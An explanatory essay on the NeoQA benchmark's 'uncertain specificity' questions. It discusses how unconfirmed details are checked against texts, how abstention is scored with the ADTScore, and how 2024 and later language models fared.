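A question about "the poodle" contains a false premise if the text mentions a cocker spaniel, but an unconfirmed detail if the text mentions only a dog. The wording could be identical in both cases, so only the text determines which type of question it is.

For each false-premise question, GPT-4o must also give the number of the outline sentence that the question contradicts, so anyone who doubts the label can check that sentence. The cost question discussed earlier has no obvious sentence to cite, which is another sign that its label is wrong. For an uncertain specificity question, GPT-4o only explains what is unknown. No single sentence can show that a detail is unconfirmed, because another might confirm or contradict it. Near the end of a storyline,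 a checker would have to consider about 200 outline sentences.

The uncertain specificity prompt appears to be an incompletely edited copy of the false-premise prompt. Its first line still describes the task as generating "false-premise questions", while a later line calls them "unknown-premise questions". A more serious error is that the rule about keeping the question close to the parent still ends with an instruction to make changes "that contradict the two sentences". The same wording appears in the false-premise prompt and suits that prompt's purpose, but here it conflicts with the ban on details that any sentence refutes.

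A model that followed the leftover words would write a false-premise question and label it as the wrong type. It's unclear how often this happened. The prompt repeats the ban on refuted details several times, and neither published example, on labor or meditation, contains one. A mislabeled question would still have the correct answer key, because "Unanswerable" is right for both types. The mistake would leave a tested model's overall score unchanged but make any comparison between the two types less reliable. Human annotators could easily miss it too, since they judged only whether each question had an answer.

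### Asking for an unrecorded detail

A writer can also make a question unanswerable by asking for a detail that nobody recorded. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) invented events set between 2030 and 2035, including sporting events and natural disasters, to study how models learn new facts through training. As part of that training, they had a model write "hyperspecific" questions that could not be answered from the facts about an event, such as what the temperature was that day.

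That question takes for granted only that the event happened, which the facts confirm. The temperature is missing, but the question makes no claim about it. To turn it into an uncertain specificity question, a writer would have to assume a temperature and ask for something else. For Amber Glaze Delights, the two versions might be:

- "What was the temperature on the restaurant's launch day?"
- "How many visitors came to the restaurant on its launch day, when the temperature reached 30 degrees?"

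The outline gives no temperature, so neither question can be answered as written. But a model looking for an answer will find none for the first question and "over 500" for the second. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) directly compares these two forms, one asking about a missing fact and the other asserting it.

Zheng and colleagues also built ParallelAbstain, a test of 258 unanswerable questions that mixes requests for unrecorded details with questions about events the model never learned about. A question about an unknown earthquake in 2033 assumes, without confirmation, that the earthquake happened. This assumption is much larger than one added detail and easier to notice, because the earthquake's name is unfamiliar. In an uncertain specificity question, everything except the added detail matches the text.

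## How to check that the context neither confirms nor refutes the detail

The writing rules ban any detail that a sentence in the text confirms or refutes, but it is hard to tell whether a question follows them. Missing a confirmation is a more serious mistake than missing a refutation, because a question with a confirmed detail has an answer that the answer key marks as an error. If the text refutes the detail, "Unanswerable" is still correct, but the question is really a false-premise question.

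Both are easy to miss, because readers take more from a text than its sentences strictly imply.

### Hints that a writer can take back

According to one article about Amber Glaze Delights, "some former patrons" pledged to avoid the restaurant. Suppose a question mentions the boycott "that most former patrons joined". Many readers will feel the article rules this out, since a reporter who knew most had joined would have written "most".

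Linguists call this kind of suggestion an implicature. In the example from *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020), saying that Jo ate some of the cake suggests that Jo didn't eat all of it. But the speaker can add "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without self-contradiction, which would be impossible if the first sentence logically ruled that out. By this test, "most former patrons" is an open detail, because most of them could have joined without making any sentence of the article false.

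Real readers apply the test less consistently. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) describes the view that the topic of conversation determines whether "some" implies "not all". If people are discussing whether all the students passed an exam, "some students passed" means that not all did. If they only want to know whether anyone passed, it may leave open that everyone did. A news article has no single topic of this kind, so two careful readers can disagree about whether "some former patrons" implies "not all".

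Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) found such a split in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*. They studied sentence pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. Another team had already shown each pair to 100 people. In one pair, the text says that some of the most authentic papyrus in Egypt is on sale at the Pharaonic Village, and the statement says that the Village is the only place to buy authentic papyrus. Almost equal numbers of people chose "neutral" and "contradiction" for this pair.

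### Details that readers take as given

The most common source of disagreement in Jiang and de Marneffe's sample was an inference that is likely but not certain. In one pair, somebody says "It's absurd but I can't help it" and Sir James nods. Of 100 annotators, 63 said the text implied that Sir James thinks it's absurd, and 35 said it didn't settle the matter. Such an inference is a bigger problem for an uncertain specificity question than an implicature from "some", because readers who draw it treat an open detail as confirmed.

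Their sample also includes sentences that repeat a text and add a little to it, which is almost exactly what the writer of an uncertain specificity question does. How many people accepted the addition varied enormously:

| What the text reports | What the new sentence adds | Annotators who judged it implied |
|---|---|---|
| 58% of a hospital company's beds are empty | "said the report" | 97 of 100 |
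| Current history adds a major point | "American" history | 32 of 100 |
| Visitors can hire windsurfing equipment in Tel Aviv | "all year round" | 7 of 100 |

None of the three texts implies the addition. Jiang and de Marneffe explain the differences partly by how far each addition is from the main point of its sentence. "Said the report" is an aside at the end, "American" modifies the subject, and "all year round" changes the whole claim. They had 51 sentences of this kind, and at least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed on a label for only about a quarter of them. (These were pairs that had already divided people, so agreement on ordinary pairs would be higher.)

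An added detail in a description, such as the guided meditation in Liana Frey's session, is also incidental, so people who check these questions will tend to accept some unsupported details. A human vote for the parent question's answer may mean that the text confirms the detail, or only that the voter accepted it without confirmation.

### What silence means

Even readers who ignore hints and likelihoods must decide how to treat a fact that the text never mentions. Researchers in logic and databases distinguish three policies for doing so. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) illustrates them with a software service whose record shows that it passed its tests but doesn't mention whether it has approval to go live.

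- Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown, so the service may or may not have approval.
- Under the closed-world assumption, a missing fact is false, so the service doesn't have approval.
- Under the local closed-world assumption, a missing fact is false only for the kinds of fact that the record covers completely. If the record lists every approval, this service has none. If it doesn't, nobody can tell.

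NeoQA needs the open-world assumption. Under the closed-world assumption, any detail the context doesn't confirm would count as false, so every uncertain specificity question would become a false-premise question. For example, the claim that Renek questioned the certification program's ability to address exploitative labor would be false simply because no sentence mentions it.

The outline is the whole record of the invented events, in that no further facts about them exist anywhere else, but an event it omits could still have happened. For example, the outline doesn't mention Renek eating breakfast, but that doesn't mean he skipped it.

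Ordinary prose often implies that its information on a particular point is complete, though, and a checker has to notice where it does, because any added detail on that point is then refuted. The outline says the restaurant's dessert menu "includes dishes such as" three it names, so the context neither confirms nor refutes a fourth. If it said "the menu consists of" those three, a fourth would be refuted. The doubtful label on the question about the program's cost also depends on whether the context is read as complete.

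Current models have trouble applying the local policy even when the prompt explains it. Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 small cases and gave each one to six models under all three policies. The prompt stated the policy, including which kinds of fact were complete. In 192 of the cases, the right answer depends on the policy. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all the questions correctly, but got all three versions right in only 77.4% of those 192 cases. Where the local policy made a missing fact false, DeepSeek V4 Pro called it false 62% of the time, and Mistral Medium 3.5 did so 57% of the time. Both always answered "unknown" correctly where the record was incomplete. Llama 4 Maverick made almost no mistakes of either kind, which suggests that the questions were clear.

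So a model that checks added details will probably be better at recognizing that the context leaves a detail open than at noticing that a list is complete. But the cases are short and formal, and news articles don't label their lists as complete. A question writer can avoid much of this problem by not adding items to lists.

### One event or two

A text can refute a detail only if both concern the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "a boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both sentences are about the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues needed a single policy on this for their captions, and found that either choice gives bad results. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, only sweeping general claims can contradict each other. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for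 lunch today", because one event can't be both. Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by tying every sentence to one photographed scene, so that annotators would naturally take "the dog" in a new caption to be the dog in the old one.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports that, surprisingly, this did not cause serious disagreement in a later and more varied collection. After some trial and error with the instructions and discussion with the annotators, agreement was nearly as high as for the photo captions. So people can apply a shared policy if someone works it out with them.

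Automatic checkers trained on such collections also learn the assumption and apply it to texts where it is false. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, paired factual claims with sentences from Wikipedia pages that were mostly about something else. One claim was that Sabbir Khan debuted as a director in 2001. In the Wikipedia sentence, an unidentified "he" made his debut in 2009. A widely used entailment model labeled this a contradiction, although "he" may not be Khan.

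The researchers labelled 1,143 such pairs by hand, and only 66 were real contradictions. A model trained on five standard collections found most of the 66, but only 16% of the pairs it flagged as contradictions were real ones. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose model, the figure was 37%. These figures exaggerate the problem for a present-day checker, because the models are old and the researchers deliberately chose pairs that an entailment model had already classified as support or contradiction. Even so, a careless test for "refuted" will wrongly mark some details as refuted and discard good uncertain specificity questions.

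NeoQA partly solves this problem. GPT-4o tagged each named person, place and organization in the outlines and articles with an identifier, which shows whether two mentions of Renek refer to the same woman. But GPT-4o was told to tag events only if they have names, so an unnamed workshop or one-on-one session has no identifier.

Suppose the context says that the pastry chef Lanika Syrell held workshops where she taught visitors to make a mille-feuille, and a question describes her as the chef "who taught visitors to make the pavlova". The context refutes this detail if the question refers to those workshops, but leaves it open if she could have held another one. Chen and colleagues added a fourth label, "ambiguous", for cases like this, where the verdict depends on a reference that the text doesn't settle.

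### Which questions survive when articles are removed

Removing articles affects the two kinds of altered question differently. If the full outline neither confirms nor refutes a detail, no selection of its sentences can do so either, because the full outline implies everything the selection does. But a detail that the full outline confirms or refutes can become open, because its status may depend on a sentence that the selection leaves out.

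| Status of the detail in the full outline | Possible status in a selection of its sentences |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | Confirmed or open |
| Refuted | Refuted or open |
| Open | Open |

An uncertain specificity question can therefore be paired with any faithful set of articles, but a false-premise question remains one only if the articles include the evidence that refutes it. For example, one of NeoQA's altered questions credits Liana Frey's session to a man named Marcel Ortridge. Without the article that identifies Frey as the person who held the session, a reader can't tell who held it, so the articles neither confirm nor refute the premise.

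NeoQA's design ensures that the articles include the sentence that refutes a false premise, assuming that the sentence really does refute it. The writer of a false-premise question has to alter an answerable parent question so that it contradicts one of the parent's two sentences. Glockner and colleagues give the model the same articles for the altered question as for the parent, and those articles must contain both sentences.

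The argument covers strict implication but not the looser inferences that readers make, which further text can overturn. For example, according to the outline of the restaurant's first event, reservations were fully booked for the first week. A reader who sees only that sentence may conclude that nobody could eat there that week without a reservation. In the next sentence, however, the organizers set aside a few places each day for walk-ins. Suppose a question describes the retired chef Dorian Vex as someone who "walked in without a reservation". The full outline neither confirms nor refutes this, but an article that omits the sentence about walk-ins seems to refute it.

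A selection of articles can seem to confirm a detail in the same way, which is worse. So checking only the outline is not enough, even if every article is faithful to it. Somebody has to check the articles given to the model.

### What the NeoQA checks covered

Glockner and colleagues checked their data in three ways, and each way reaches only part of the requirement.

The first was a filter that required GPT-4o to answer every two-step parent question from its chosen outline sentences alone. GPT-4o failed on 362 of 1,201 parents (30.1%). The researchers discarded those parents and everything derived from them, which cut the uncertain specificity questions by 30.5%, from 4,245 to 2,952. The two percentages are close, as one would expect when the researchers tested only the parents and not the altered questions. The filter makes the parent questions sounder, so a model's failure on an altered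 version is less likely to come from a muddled original. But it would not remove an altered question whose detail the outline confirmed if the parent passed.

Running the same filter on the altered questions would have been simple, since the correct response is "Unknown". But GPT-4o would have removed sound questions that it answered incorrectly along with the faulty ones, leaving a test that was easy for GPT-4o.

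The second check used an entailment model, T5-XXL, to compare every outline sentence with every article in the same storyline, a total of 380,880 pairs. The model tested only whether the article implied the sentence.

| Outline sentences | Pairs | Judged as expected | Judged the opposite | No usable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for the article | 10,675 | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Not selected | 370,205 | 92.2% | 0.5% | 7.3% |

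This is good evidence that the articles contain the facts they should and seldom reveal the others. When assembling contexts, Glockner and colleagues also left out articles where the entailment model's label didn't match the record of what the article should contain. But the hypotheses were always outline sentences, never statements such as "the session included guided meditation". Even if it had been given such statements, the model couldn't have separated refuted details from open ones, because it had a single label for everything that an article doesn't imply.

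The third check used people. Three annotators judged each of 350 questions, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the answer key:

| Question type | Questions | Majority agreed with the key | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step, answerable | 100 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Time-span, answerable | 50 | 98% | 0.55 |
| False premise | 100 | 93% | 0.39 |
| Uncertain specificity | 100 | 87% | 0.39 |

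Only this check looked at the added details themselves, and the uncertain specificity questions scored lowest, with a kappa of 0.39. That is lower than the 0.60 for neutral captions in the collection by Bowman and colleagues, and lower than the 0.658 that Kim and colleagues obtained when two of them judged whether a whole Wikipedia page supported a presupposition. The comparison is a little unfair, because kappa drops when nearly all the votes go to one option. For example, if 80% of the individual votes were for "unanswerable", a kappa of 0.39 would mean that two annotators agreed on about 80% of the questions.

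Early trials had shown that finding a subtle mismatch in long articles was too hard for annotators, so the researchers showed them only the parent's two outline sentences. The annotators chose between the parent's answer and a statement that the question was invalid, each with a justification written by a language model. In the meditation example, the justification for "invalid" was that the articles don't confirm the use of guided meditation. Because the unsupported detail was already identified, the annotator only had to decide whether it mattered.

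"Invalid" also seems to have been the right choice for every question in this format. Annotators saw the answerable questions in a different format, with full articles and three options. An annotator who noticed the pattern could have matched the answer key without reading anything. Since both features make agreement easier, 87% may overstate how often people would reach the same verdict unaided.

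Showing two sentences also left several things untested:

- **The rest of the outline.** Any other sentence could confirm or refute the detail, as with the tent next to the restaurant.
- **Facts from the knowledge base.** The articles can include background that the question writer never saw, such as "Founded in 2023" in the sample article on the restaurant. That article would refute "founded in 2022" in a question and confirm "founded in 2023".
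- **Hedged speculation.** Because the articles may contain rumor and speculation, one of them could wonder aloud whether Renek had farm workers in mind. Such a sentence implies nothing about what she wrote, but a reader could fairly take it as some support for the labor question's premise.

The last two also limit the argument about removing articles, which assumes that articles contain only what the outline implies. The entailment check could not detect either one, because it tested only whether outline sentences appear in the articles, not whether the articles contain anything else.

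### What mislabeled questions do to a score

Suppose the annotators were right about all 13 disputed questions, so that the text confirms the detail in 13% of the uncertain specificity questions. A perfect reader would answer those questions and abstain on the rest, but would score 87% because those answers would be wrong according to the key.

A model that always chose "Unanswerable" would score 100% on these questions, so a score above 87% would be a sign of excessive caution, not better reading. This ceiling is uncertain because the sample is small, and 87 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of agreement from about 79% to 92%.

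Mislabeled questions matter much less for interpreting a low score. Let *q* be the share of mislabeled questions and *s* a model's measured score. The model's abstention rate on the truly open questions must lie between (*s* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), if it abstained on every mislabeled question, and *s*/(1 − *q*), if it answered them all. If about one in eight questions is mislabeled, a measured score of 30% means a true rate between 20% and 34%, so the model still answers most of the open questions.

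The effect on the overall result is also small. Uncertain specificity questions make up 1,250 of the 4,802 unanswerable items in the main experiment. If 13% of them were wrong and everything else were right, a perfect reader would score 96.6% on unanswerable items. NeoQA's main score, the ADTScore, combines accuracy on answerable and unanswerable items, and the perfect reader's would be 98.3 out of 100. If the 7% of false-premise questions on which annotators disagreed with the key were also counted as errors, it would fall to 97.3.

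Counting every disagreement as an error gives only a rough estimate. Some annotators may have accepted a detail that the sentences don't support, as 97 out of 100 did with "said the report". In those cases the key is right, and the true error rate is lower than 13%. But the annotators couldn't object to a detail that a third sentence confirms, so the true rate could also be higher.

### A stricter check

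A better procedure would check separately whether the full text that the model receives confirms the detail and whether it refutes it. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) defines two rules that show why one test isn't enough. Under the strict rule, a reader accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it. Under the lenient rule, a reader rejects a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. Neither rule alone can identify open details, because the strict rule rejects them along with refuted ones and the lenient rule accepts them along with confirmed ones. Applying both rules identifies them, since they are the details on which the rules disagree.

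Two yes-or-no tests have four possible results:

| Does the text confirm the detail? | Does the text refute the detail? | Verdict | What to do with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Open | Keep it |
| Yes | No | Confirmed | Discard it, or use it as an answerable question |
| No | Yes | Refuted | Move it to the false-premise questions |
| Yes | Yes | The text contradicts itself | Repair the text or discard the question |

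*Clause-Factored Bilateral State Grounding and Scoped Passivity for Counterfactual Open-World Deductive Reasoning* (2026) also uses separate channels for support and refutation, inside a reasoning system. The fourth possible result, that a detail is both supported and refuted, would be useful for NeoQA, whose storylines may contain many inconsistencies.

For each question, the check could run like this:

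1. Write the detail out as a separate statement and specify what it is about. "The session included guided meditation" becomes "the one-on-one session that Liana Frey held with Esra Kolgren on June 1 repeatedly included guided meditation".
2. Give the statement to at least two models, preferably not the one that wrote the question, and have each run both tests on the full set of articles. A model that answers yes must cite the sentences that justify it.
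3. Repeat both tests on the outline together with the knowledge-base entries. If the outline leaves the detail open but the articles don't, the articles have added something.
4. Send every disagreement to human reviewers, whether it is between models or between texts, along with a random sample of the details that everyone called open.

The first step matters because models tend to verify the most prominent part of a claim and accept the rest. Liu and colleagues showed this with false claims whose main point was true but which got a less obvious relationship wrong. On claims about scientific charts, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 87% of ordinary false claims but only 61% of this kind. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 93% to 88%. A checker that received the whole question could make the same mistake as the models under test.

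Isolating the detail won't make the checker reliable by itself. When Liu and colleagues prompted Gemini 3 Flash to list every part of a claim and accept the claim only if every part had support, it rejected more false claims but also more true ones. It became stricter but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Here, a checker that is too strict about confirmation would label confirmed details as open, which is the mistake that makes the answer key wrong. Two models that share this fault will agree with each other, so the random sample in the fourth step is meant to catch it.

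The human reviewers would need a different task from the one NeoQA's annotators had. They should see the cited passages without a justification for either side. They should also receive some details that the text clearly confirms or refutes, so that "open" isn't always the right response. They also need to know which policy on silence applies.

Training can help people judge the looser inferences. For *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025), six experts learned to separate what a text states outright from what a reader can reasonably infer with shared background knowledge. Their majority label matched the intended one 94% of the time on both neutral and implied sentences. The instructions could also include a wording test from *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022). If a text implies a statement, adding that statement after "In fact" should sound redundant. "Some former patrons joined the boycott.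 In fact, most of them did" isn't redundant, so the first sentence doesn't confirm the second. To check for refutation, the same test can be applied to the opposite statement. "In fact, most of them did not" also adds information, so the first sentence doesn't refute the detail either, and the detail is open.

Reviewers will still disagree about some details, and Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that the reason matters. People may read the text the same way but differ over how likely something is, as with Sir James's nod, in which case the writer needs a less likely detail. They may also have different events in mind, which the writer can fix by rewriting the question to identify the event.

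## How answers are scored, and how models have done

In NeoQA's main experiment, a model receives a question, seven answer options and every article in the storyline dated no later than the question. A parent question comes with 12 to 120 articles, with an average of 83. About eight of them contain a fact needed to answer it. The input averages about 28,000 tokens and can exceed 45,000.

Glockner and colleagues always include "Unanswerable" among the options because earlier research found that such an option helps models decline to answer. Models might therefore abstain less often if they had to reply in their own words.

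The twelve test storylines provide 5,959 items:

| Type of question | Answerable items | Unanswerable items |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step (the parent questions) | 625 | 1,239 |
| Time-span | 532 | 1,063 |
| False-premise | none | 1,250 |
| Uncertain specificity | none | 1,250 |
| Total | 1,157 | 4,802 |

The unanswerable items in the first two rows are insufficient-evidence questions. For these, the researchers removed every article that contained one of the needed facts. They also randomly drew two false-premise and two uncertain specificity questions for each of the 625 parents, and kept the parent's articles.

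### Why plain accuracy is a poor score

A program that always chose "Unanswerable" would get 80.6% of these items right, because that share of them has no answer. Qwen2.5 32B, the best model in the main experiment, got about 48% right.

On most benchmarks, by contrast, every question has an answer and abstaining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so an unsure model loses nothing by guessing. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and his colleagues argued in September 2025 that scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing.

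Abstaining can lower a model's overall accuracy. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, from Hacks/Hackers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted but only 55.7% overall, because it declined to answer 13% of all the questions. Guessing on those would have raised its overall accuracy by more than two points, even if only one guess in five had been right.

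One remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *w* points, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *w*/(1 + *w*). With no penalty, any chance of being right is enough. With a penalty of 3 points, the chance must be above 75%.

NeoQA takes another approach. It includes items on which abstaining is correct and measures accuracy on them separately. Let *a* be the share of answerable items that the model answers correctly, and *u* the share of unanswerable items on which it chooses "Unanswerable". The main score is the harmonic mean of the two:

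ADTScore = 2*au* / (*a* + *u*)

A model that always abstains has a *u* of 100% but an *a* of zero, and a model that never abstains has a *u* of zero, however good its answers are. Both score zero because the top of the fraction is zero. An ordinary average would give the first model 50 and the second up to 50.

For Qwen2.5 32B, the calculation is:

- Answerable items: (625 × 79.4% + 532 × 67.3%) / 1,157 = 73.8%
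- Unanswerable items: (1,239 × 41.7% + 1,063 × 62.1% + 1,250 × 38.6% + 1,250 × 26.7%) / 4,802 = 41.5%
- ADTScore: 2 × 73.8 × 41.5 / (73.8 + 41.5) = 53.1

The published score is 53.2, and the difference is within the rounding of the published accuracies.

The harmonic mean gives more weight to whichever accuracy is lower. For this model, one more point of accuracy on unanswerable items would raise the score by about 0.8, while one more point on answerable items would raise it by less than 0.3.

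The ADTScore is a poor measure of how a model handles uncertain specificity questions in particular, because they are only a quarter of the unanswerable items. With its other responses unchanged, Qwen2.5 32B would have scored 47 if it had answered all of these questions and 67 if it had abstained on all of them.

A middling ADTScore also doesn't prove that a model can tell answerable items from unanswerable ones. Suppose a model abstains on a random half of all items and answers the rest, always correctly where an answer exists. Then *a* and *u* are both 50%, and so is the score. If only a share *c* of its answers to answerable items are correct, the highest score it can get by abstaining at random is 2*c*/(1 + √*c*)², which is about 45% when *c* is 80%. Scores in the forties may therefore reflect only a willingness to abstain.

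Qwen2.5 32B did better than that. It abstained on 41.5% of the unanswerable items and on at most 26.2% of the answerable ones, since it answered 73.8% of those correctly.

### Results for models from 2024

Glockner and colleagues tested seven models with openly available weights, four from Microsoft's Phi3 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, all released in 2024. Licensing and legal restrictions kept them from testing larger ones. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-4 Turbo on only a random sample of 499 items. The numbers in brackets are each model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

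| Model | ADTScore | Parent questions answered correctly | Abstained on false premise | Abstained on uncertain specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 mini (3.8) | 12.9 | 79.8% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Phi3 small (7) | 23.5 | 80.5% | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Phi3 medium (14) | 19.9 | 79.7% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Phi3.5 MoE (16 × 3.8) | 32.4 | 82.9% | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (7) | 31.5 | 67.5% | 16.2% | 21.8% |
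| Qwen2.5 14B (14) | 51.6 | 76.3% | 42.8% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (32) | 53.2 | 79.4% | 38.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (sample) | 42.4 | 88% | 15% | 15% |

Qwen2.5 14B had the best result on uncertain specificity questions, 32.7%, so even it answered about two thirds of them. Mislabeled questions can't explain this, since the human annotators disagreed with the answer key on only 13%. Badly formatted replies can't explain it either, because the models gave a readable choice 99.2% of the time.

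Size made less difference than model family. Phi3 medium and Qwen2.5 14B have the same number of parameters and answered similar shares of the parent questions correctly, but Qwen abstained on uncertain specificity questions six times as often. The largest Qwen model did worse on these questions than the middle one. GPT-4 Turbo was the best at answering parent questions but abstained on only 15% of the uncertain specificity questions. Its sample contained only about 105 of them, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9% and 23%.

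Some of this abstention may not be due to the added detail, because a cautious model also abstains on questions it could answer. Qwen2.5 14B answered 76.3% of the parent questions correctly, so it abstained on at most 23.7% of them. It abstained on 32.7% of the uncertain specificity versions, so adding the detail raised its abstention by at least 9 points. For Qwen2.5 32B, the increase was at least 6 points. For the other five open models, the accuracies alone don't show that the detail increased abstention.

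Glockner and colleagues ran each of the seven open models with two kinds of prompt, one asking for step-by-step reasoning. In 12 of the 14 configurations, the model abstained less often on uncertain specificity questions than on false-premise ones. The exceptions were Phi3 mini and Qwen2.5 7B without step-by-step reasoning. Both question types have the same correct option, so the difference in accuracy shows only that models accept an unverified detail more readily than a refuted one.

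How often models abstained on the insufficient-evidence questions depended on which fact was missing. A two-step question can lack the fact that contains the answer, the fact that identifies the bridge entity, or both. Models abstained most often when both were missing and least often when only the bridge fact was missing. Without the bridge fact, the answer is still in the articles, but nothing connects it to the person the question describes. When models answered anyway, they gave the parent question's answer between 70% and 91% of the time, as if the missing fact were there. When the answer itself was missing, they mostly picked a distractor.

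Uncertain specificity questions resemble the harder case. Both facts are still in the articles, and a model that matches most of the question's wording will find the answer to the parent question.

### Right on the parent, wrong on the altered version

Glockner and colleagues found that models were less likely to abstain on an uncertain specificity version of a question when they had answered the parent question correctly. One might expect the opposite if models abstained because they read carefully. The paper measured this with the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no results that runs from −1 to 1. The two results were whether the model answered the parent correctly and whether it abstained on the altered version.

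The coefficient was −0.263 for Qwen2.5 14B, −0.250 for Qwen2.5 32B, and between −0.13 and −0.15 for the next three models. It was close to zero for the two smallest Phi3 models, which hardly ever abstained.

Combined with the accuracies in the table, Qwen2.5 32B's coefficient of −0.250 implies that it abstained on about 21% of the altered questions whose parents it had answered correctly, but on about 48% of those whose parents it had got wrong. It handled both versions correctly in only about 17% of pairs, compared with about 20% for Qwen2.5 14B.

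Glockner and colleagues interpret the pattern as shortcut reasoning, in which a model that can find the parent's answer tends to give it whether or not the question still fits the articles. The correlation was even stronger for missing bridge facts, at −0.374 for Qwen2.5 32B, which supports this interpretation.

But a negative correlation would also appear if models abstained on questions that are long and hard to follow. A model that abstains on both versions of such a question is scored wrong on the parent and right on the altered version, without having detected the detail. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how many errors on parent questions were abstentions rather than wrong answers.

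The 21% is more informative than the table's 26.7% under either explanation. When Qwen2.5 32B could answer a question, an added detail stopped it from answering only about one time in five.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Telling the models to reason step by step had mixed effects:

| Model | Parent questions, without → with | Uncertain specificity, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3 mini | 79.8% → 53.8% | 1.2% → 37.7% |
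| Phi3 small | 80.5% → 81.6% | 4.5% → 5.0% |
| Phi3 medium | 79.7% → 72.9% | 5.5% → 12.2% |
| Phi3.5 MoE | 82.9% → 78.1% | 6.7% → 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.5% → 63.4% | 21.8% → 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.3% → 75.8% | 32.7% → 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.4% → 82.7% | 26.7% → 19.4% |

All four Phi3 models abstained more often on uncertain specificity questions, and all three Qwen models less often.

With step-by-step reasoning, Phi3 mini abstained on 37.7% of uncertain specificity questions, the highest rate of any model, and its ADTScore rose from 12.9 to 41.9. It abstained at similar rates on the other three types, with 42.7% for two-step questions with missing evidence, 43.8% for time-span questions with missing evidence and 41.9% for false-premise questions. Without step-by-step reasoning, its rates for the four types ranged from 0.6% to 27.4%. Its accuracy on the parent questions fell by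 26 points. The higher scores probably don't reflect better reading, because a model that abstained on about four in ten items regardless of their content would produce similar figures.

Qwen2.5 32B changed in the other direction. Step-by-step reasoning made it slightly better at answering parent questions and clearly worse at rejecting altered ones.

### More articles and different prompts

To isolate the effect of irrelevant articles, Glockner and colleagues added 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of them to the same questions. Each larger set contained the smaller ones. The uncertain specificity items came from 418 questions. Every model did best with no irrelevant articles. Most of the decline came with the first 20, and performance was fairly stable after that. The two smallest models declined most, and the two larger Qwen models declined least.

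Part of the difficulty is therefore finding and comparing the right sentences among many others. But models also answered altered questions when they had only the two relevant articles to read. Phi3 medium rarely abstained even then, and with 80 more articles, it increasingly chose distractors that looked relevant.

The wording of the instructions mattered too. The researchers wrote five prompts that differed in complexity and in how much they emphasized mismatches between question and evidence. They tried each one on the three development storylines, without irrelevant articles, and chose the prompt with the best ADTScore for each model. This table follows the abstention rate on uncertain specificity questions from those trials to the main experiment:

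| Model | Lowest rate of the five prompts | Rate with the chosen prompt | Main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3 mini | 0.3% | 24.4% | 1.2% |
| Phi3 small | 3.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Phi3 medium | 4.8% | 13.5% | 5.5% |
| Phi3.5 MoE | 10.6% | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.4% | 29.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54.2% | 63.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.6% | 59.0% | 26.7% |

Phi3 mini abstained on 0.3% of these questions with one prompt and on 24.4% with another. Qwen2.5 32B abstained on 59.0% with its best prompt and 25.6% with its worst, a 33-point gap that is larger than the gap between most pairs of models. Its ADTScore differed much less, at 68.5 and 63.6, because the prompt with the lower abstention rate led the model to answer more of the answerable questions correctly.

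Every model abstained less in the main experiment than in the trials with the same prompt. The extra articles are the obvious reason, and the controlled experiment supports this. But the two columns also come from different storylines, and choosing the prompt that did best in the trials slightly inflates the trial figures.

Phi3 mini lost almost all of its gain. A prompt that works on two short articles may have no effect on eighty, so anyone who wants a model to abstain on long documents should test the prompt at that length.

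### What newer models add

There appear to be no published results for models from 2025 or 2026 on NeoQA's uncertain specificity questions. The closest study, *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026), used 402 of the answerable questions to examine how an article's position affects whether models use it. Five models read 18 articles each, two of them relevant. The newest was Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model that can reason at length before it answers. When it did, its accuracy on the NeoQA questions was about the same with the 16 irrelevant articles as without them.

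As a check, Zhang and colleagues removed all the articles. Four of the five models then chose "Unanswerable" at least 94% of the time. The fifth, Qwen2.5 7B, chose it for 61% of the questions. In the main NeoQA experiment, it abstained on 22% of uncertain specificity questions. So these models do use the option when they are given no articles, but they have difficulty when the articles nearly match the question.

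AbstentionBench covers a wider range of questions. Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The models replied in free text. A smaller model judged whether each reply counted as abstaining, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

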